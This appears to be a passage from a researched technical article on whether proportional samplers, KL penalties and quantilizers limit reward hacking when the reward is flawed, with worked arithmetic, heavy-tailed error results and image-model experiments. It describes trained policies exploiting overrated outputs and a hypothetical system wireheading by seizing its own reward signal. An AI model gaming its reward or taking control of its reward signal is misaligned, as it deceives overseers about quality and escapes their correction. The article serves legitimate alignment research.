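|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | R | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | R⁴ | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | R | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | exp(r) | 8.1 | 89% |

Ten overrated outputs would make up half of all draws at β = 3 under the power form and at β = 0.77 under the exponential form. The 2021 molecule experiments used an exponent of 10, which in this example would produce about one sound output in ten million draws.

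In language-model training, the target distribution is often even sharper. At the regularization weight of 0.001 mentioned earlier, overrating some answers by only 0.01 makes them more probable in total than the sound ones, unless they were more than 22,000 times rarer to begin with.

Proportional sampling also preserves every error in the reward's ranking. *GARDO* (2025) makes this point about image generators with a KL penalty. If two images are equally likely under the reference model and the worse one wrongly gets a higher reward, the worse one is more likely under the target distribution. A low β only makes the difference smaller.

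### When the reference model helps

A reference model can keep exploits rare. When the target is π_ref(x) exp(βr(x))/Z and all rewards lie within a range of width w, any set of outputs is at most e^(βw) times as likely under the target as under the reference model. This holds because each output's weight is at most π_ref(x) exp(β × highest reward), while Z is at least exp(β × lowest reward).

For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reference model produces an overrated answer once in a million attempts. At λ = 0.2 (β = 5), the target produces one at most 148 times in a million. At λ = 0.05 (β = 20), the bound lets the probability grow by a factor of 485 million, so it no longer limits how often the target produces such an answer.

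The bound is useful only if the reference model rarely produces exploits, which there is some reason to expect. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimization pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer reflect quality. A reference model trained on similar data would seldom produce those outputs.

A plain GFlowNet has no reference model, so in effect it starts by treating every possible object as equally likely. This can be reasonable for molecules made from well-chosen fragments, but it would be a poor starting point for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If the reward model overrated even one in a billion, the overrated strings would vastly outnumber the good answers.

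Any protection also depends on how people use the samples. In the opening example, a batch of 100 draws has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated output, and someone who keeps the draw with the highest reward will then pick an overrated one. With 1,000 draws this is practically certain, so choosing by the same flawed reward amounts to maximizing it. The hardware scheduling experiments avoided this by making the final choice with more realistic simulations.

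Good exploration can also worsen the effects of a flawed reward. Replay buffers and exploration bonuses help a sampler find rare objects with high rewards, including exploits, which it can't distinguish from good objects by reward alone. A maximizer that converges early on a mode of good objects may never find those exploits.

### The price in mediocre outputs

A low β limits the damage from errors in the reward, but it also makes less use of the reward where it is correct. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sound outputs are excellent, with a reward and true value of 5, and the other 9,900 are mediocre, with a reward and true value of 1. The ten overrated outputs still have a reward of 10 and a true value of 0.

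| β | Overrated | Excellent | Mediocre | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 7% | 19% | 74% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 31% | 39% | 31% | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 58% | 36% | 6% | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 96% | 4% | 0.001% | 9.8 | 0.2 |

At β = 1 the sampler is safe but hardly better than picking outputs at random, which would average 1.04. Increasing β raises the true value until β reaches about 3. Beyond that, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, which is reward hacking in Wang and colleagues' sense. The excellent outputs make up at most about 41% of the draws at any β.

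The best β depends on how many exploits there are and how badly the reward overrates them. If developers knew that, they could probably correct the reward instead. In practice, they would need an independent measurement of quality to decide when to stop raising β.

### Quantilizers

*Quantilizers* also limit optimization, but they use the reward only to rank outputs. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then samples one from the top fraction q in proportion to its base probability.

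The quantilizer draws from a part of the base distribution that holds only a fraction q of the probability, so it multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q. The expected harm from any side effect that the utility function leaves out is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, as long as harm is never negative. The limit is ten times when q = 0.1 and a hundred times when q = 0.01. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that quantilizing gets the most expected utility of any strategy with this kind of limit on expected harm.

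This resembles the bound for a sampler with a reference model, with 1/q in place of e^(βw), but q doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. If every output in the opening example is equally likely at the start, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks an overrated output 1% of the time. That rate would stay the same if the ten overrated outputs scored ten million instead of ten, whereas a proportional sampler would then pick one of them 99.99% of the time.

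Quantilizing can also sacrifice less quality. In the example with excellent outputs, q = 0.01 leaves about 100 candidates, of which 10 are overrated and the rest excellent. Their average true value is 4.5, twice the best that any β achieved. But at q = 0.001 only the overrated outputs remain, and the average falls to zero. So q also has to be chosen well, although the quantilizer's bound can be used to calculate in advance how much risk each value of q can add.

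*When to use quantilization* gives two conditions under which this method has the best guaranteed result. First, the part of the real goal that the explicit reward leaves out must only ever lower an action's value. Second, the people who supply the reward and the base distribution may fail to penalize some mistakes, but not ones they often make themselves.

MIRI acknowledges that the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions often have very high or very low utility. Over repeated choices, the increases in probability multiply, so quantilizing ten successive choices at q = 0.1 could make a dangerous sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans would avoid this, but it requires a way to rank the plans and sample from the best.

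### When the errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is the usual protection against a flawed reward in language-model training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows.

They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. Consider a policy that copies the reference model except that one answer in 100,000 has a reward above a million. Those few answers raise the average reward by at least 10. How much KL divergence this costs depends on how rare they were under the reference model:

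- If the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², such answers originally came up once in 10^12 attempts. The KL divergence is about 0.00015.
- If the chance is e^(−t), they were far rarer, and the KL divergence is about 10.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy's gain in reward can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Yet 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are the same as before, so the true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that this also holds for language models that write one token at a time.

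A sampler with an exponential target does just as badly. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z, the average of exp(βU) over the reference model, is infinite for every positive β, so there is no target distribution to sample from. With the power form, the target can still exist if β is low. For example, when the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², the average of U is finite but the average of U² is not, so the target exists at β = 1 but not at β = 2. At β = 1, rewards above 1,000 come up once in a thousand draws from the target, compared with once in a million from the reference model.

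A finite set of answers always has a highest reward, so Z can't be infinite. But if the largest errors are big enough, they will still make up most of Z.

The result is better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value also has no upper limit, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as the penalty weight λ approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate the independence condition. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others.

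They tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference model, but its average reward would be only 0.026 higher. These two models therefore seem to lack dangerous extreme errors, though both are small by current standards.

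Heavy-tailed errors also limit quantilizers. A quantilizer draws from the top fraction of outputs, which is the same as keeping only those above some reward threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough relative to the true value's, raising the threshold eventually gives outputs no better on average than the reference model's. Most of the outputs that pass do so because of a huge error rather than a high true value.

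Bounding the reward prevents the infinite case but not ordinary exploitation, since the rewards in the earlier tables were all bounded and were still exploited. Bounding also fails if developers apply the bound to the average reward instead of to each answer, because the policy can then reach nearly the maximum through a few extreme answers and has no incentive to improve the rest.

### Changing the update equation

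The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes changing how much each experience shifts the policy, as another way to keep the policy from optimizing a reward without limit. The post is mainly about mode collapse, and one of its examples is *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal.

In the post's example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", which has a reward of 1, or "party", which has a reward of 0.5. PPO compares each reward with V, an estimate of the average reward in that situation. Whenever the model tries "party", V falls, so the reward for the next "wedding" is again above V. The policy can therefore keep shifting towards "wedding" forever, even though its reward is only 0.5 higher.

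The post replaces V with Q(a), a separate estimate for the completion a that the model chose. The limiting policy follows in a few steps:

1. Choosing a changes its *logit* by r(a) − Q(a). A logit is a number whose exponential is proportional to the probability.
2. Each time, Q(a) also moves a fraction η of the way towards r(a). If Q(a) starts at zero, the successive changes to the logit are r(a), (1 − η)r(a), (1 − η)²r(a) and so on.
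3. These add up to r(a)/η. Once Q(a) equals r(a), the updates stop.
4. The final policy is therefore proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/η), where π₀ is the policy before training.

This is the KL-regularized target, with π₀ as the reference model and η corresponding to λ. With η = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the model ends up producing "wedding" 62% of the time.

The protection disappears when the gap in reward is large. The post describes a hypothetical system that gets 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading, and starts out wireheading 99% of the time. It gives the final probability of wireheading as 99.98%. Under the post's formula, however, the difference in reward multiplies the odds of wireheading by e^90, or about 10^39. With the starting odds included, the system would choose pizza about once in 10^41 attempts. The logits stay finite, as the post says, but in practice the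 system collapses completely onto wireheading.

A policy that stays random can also be dangerous when the reward is right. One reader gives the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for possibly injuring a human coworker. If both actions start out equally likely, the final policy chooses the dangerous one about once in 24,000 decisions. A robot that makes thousands of decisions a day could therefore risk injuring someone every few days.

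The experiments in the post are inconclusive. A small transformer played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The new rule kept a mixture of moves, but the results varied between trials and drifted slowly, perhaps towards choosing both moves equally often. If the rule does lead neural networks to choose equally often, it prevents them from exploiting the reward by removing most of the reward's effect on their choices. A planned comparison on language models failed because the models could not learn the task, a text adventure game.

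### Evidence from language models

Hu and colleagues came close to testing the safety claim in the arithmetic task described earlier, where the GFlowNet was far more accurate than PPO. The reward came from the language model's own probabilities, which often failed to distinguish good reasoning from bad. PPO learned to write high-reward sequences that weren't valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues conclude that matching the whole distribution made the GFlowNet robust to the misspecified reward.

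The GFlowNet's accuracy is impressive, but the reason for it is uncertain. Its target uses the same reward, so if an invalid sequence has a higher reward than a valid one, a perfect sampler should produce it more often. Either such sequences were too few to make up much of the total reward, or the GFlowNet never learned to produce them. Hu and colleagues filled the replay buffer with 50 correct worked examples at the start, which may have kept the GFlowNet close to valid calls. A run without those examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

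Some GFlowNet researchers prefer to avoid a learned reward. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) trains the sampler on a fixed set of objects with known rewards, because errors in a learned reward would carry over into it.

### Evidence from image models

Image generators are useful for studying reward hacking because developers often train them on learned scores for beauty or human preference. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that image quality usually improves with the score only for a short time, and can then fall as the score keeps rising. A strong KL penalty reduces this problem but can slow improvement in both the score and the actual image quality.

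Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, adapted detailed balance to this problem. Each noise-removing step, from image x_t to image x_{t+1}, counts as a construction step, and the reward model can show how a small change to the image would affect its score. To use that information, they take the logarithm of the detailed-balance equation and differentiate it with respect to x_{t+1}:

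∇ log P_F(x_{t+1}|x_t) = ∇ log P_B(x_t|x_{t+1}) + ∇ log F(x_{t+1})

The flow F(x_t) drops out because it doesn't depend on x_{t+1}. Training on the squared difference between the two sides then moves each step in a direction that reflects the reward.

Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained to sample from the reward distribution alone may over-optimize the reward and forget what natural images look like. Their main method therefore multiplies R(x)^β by the probability of the image under the original model. They subtract the original model's training equation from the new model's, which cancels the backward policy because both models share it.

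They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise a learned "aesthetic score" on prompts about animals. After 200 updates, the results were:

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | Distance from original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| ReFL (direct maximization) | 9.53 | 8.2 | 1,765 |
| DRaFT-1 (direct maximization) | 10.16 | 4.2 | 1,665 |
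| GFlowNet, reward only | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| GFlowNet, with original model | 7.20 | 19.4 | 1,065 |
| GFlowNet, with original model and gradients | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |

The two direct maximizers got the highest scores but lost most of their variety and moved far from natural images. The gradient-informed GFlowNet raised the score more than DDPO did while staying about as close to the original images. Including the original model in the target was not enough by itself to limit drift, since the version without gradients drifted further on average than the GFlowNet trained only on the reward. But its distance varied so much between runs that this difference may be due to chance.

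These results favour the gradient-informed method, but they don't show that its target is safe. The aesthetic score is the logarithm of R, and Liu and colleagues tried values of β between 5,000 and 10,000. Even at 5,000, a 0.01 increase in an image's score multiplies its odds by e^50. A perfectly trained sampler might therefore exploit small errors in the score almost as much as a maximizer would. Higher values of β also led to less variety and more drift. The method may have stayed close to natural images partly because training stopped after 200 updates.

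The comparison also doesn't measure true quality. It measures drift as distance from the original images, but an image can also move away from them by getting better. The direct maximizers also reached much higher scores, so part of their extra damage may come from optimizing harder. Liu and colleagues partly account for this difference in scores by plotting diversity and drift against the score throughout training, and their method had the better tradeoff.

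### The missing test

Testing the safety claim requires training a sampler on one reward and evaluating it on another, and very few experiments do this. A search of papers since 2025 found none that scored a proportional sampler on both a proxy and a separate true reward.

The scheduling and protein studies described earlier came close to testing this, but their results support different answers. In scheduling, a varied batch helped, but only because the researchers tested a hundred candidates afterwards. In protein design, a standard GFlowNet method produced worse sequences than a method that stayed near a natural protein.

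A fair test would compare a GFlowNet, a soft reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same target, an ordinary maximizer and a quantilizer at equal average proxy reward. Otherwise the weakest optimizer may look safest only because it has learned the least. The test would also need to vary β and the number of exploits, which, based on the arithmetic, seem to matter more than the choice of training loss.
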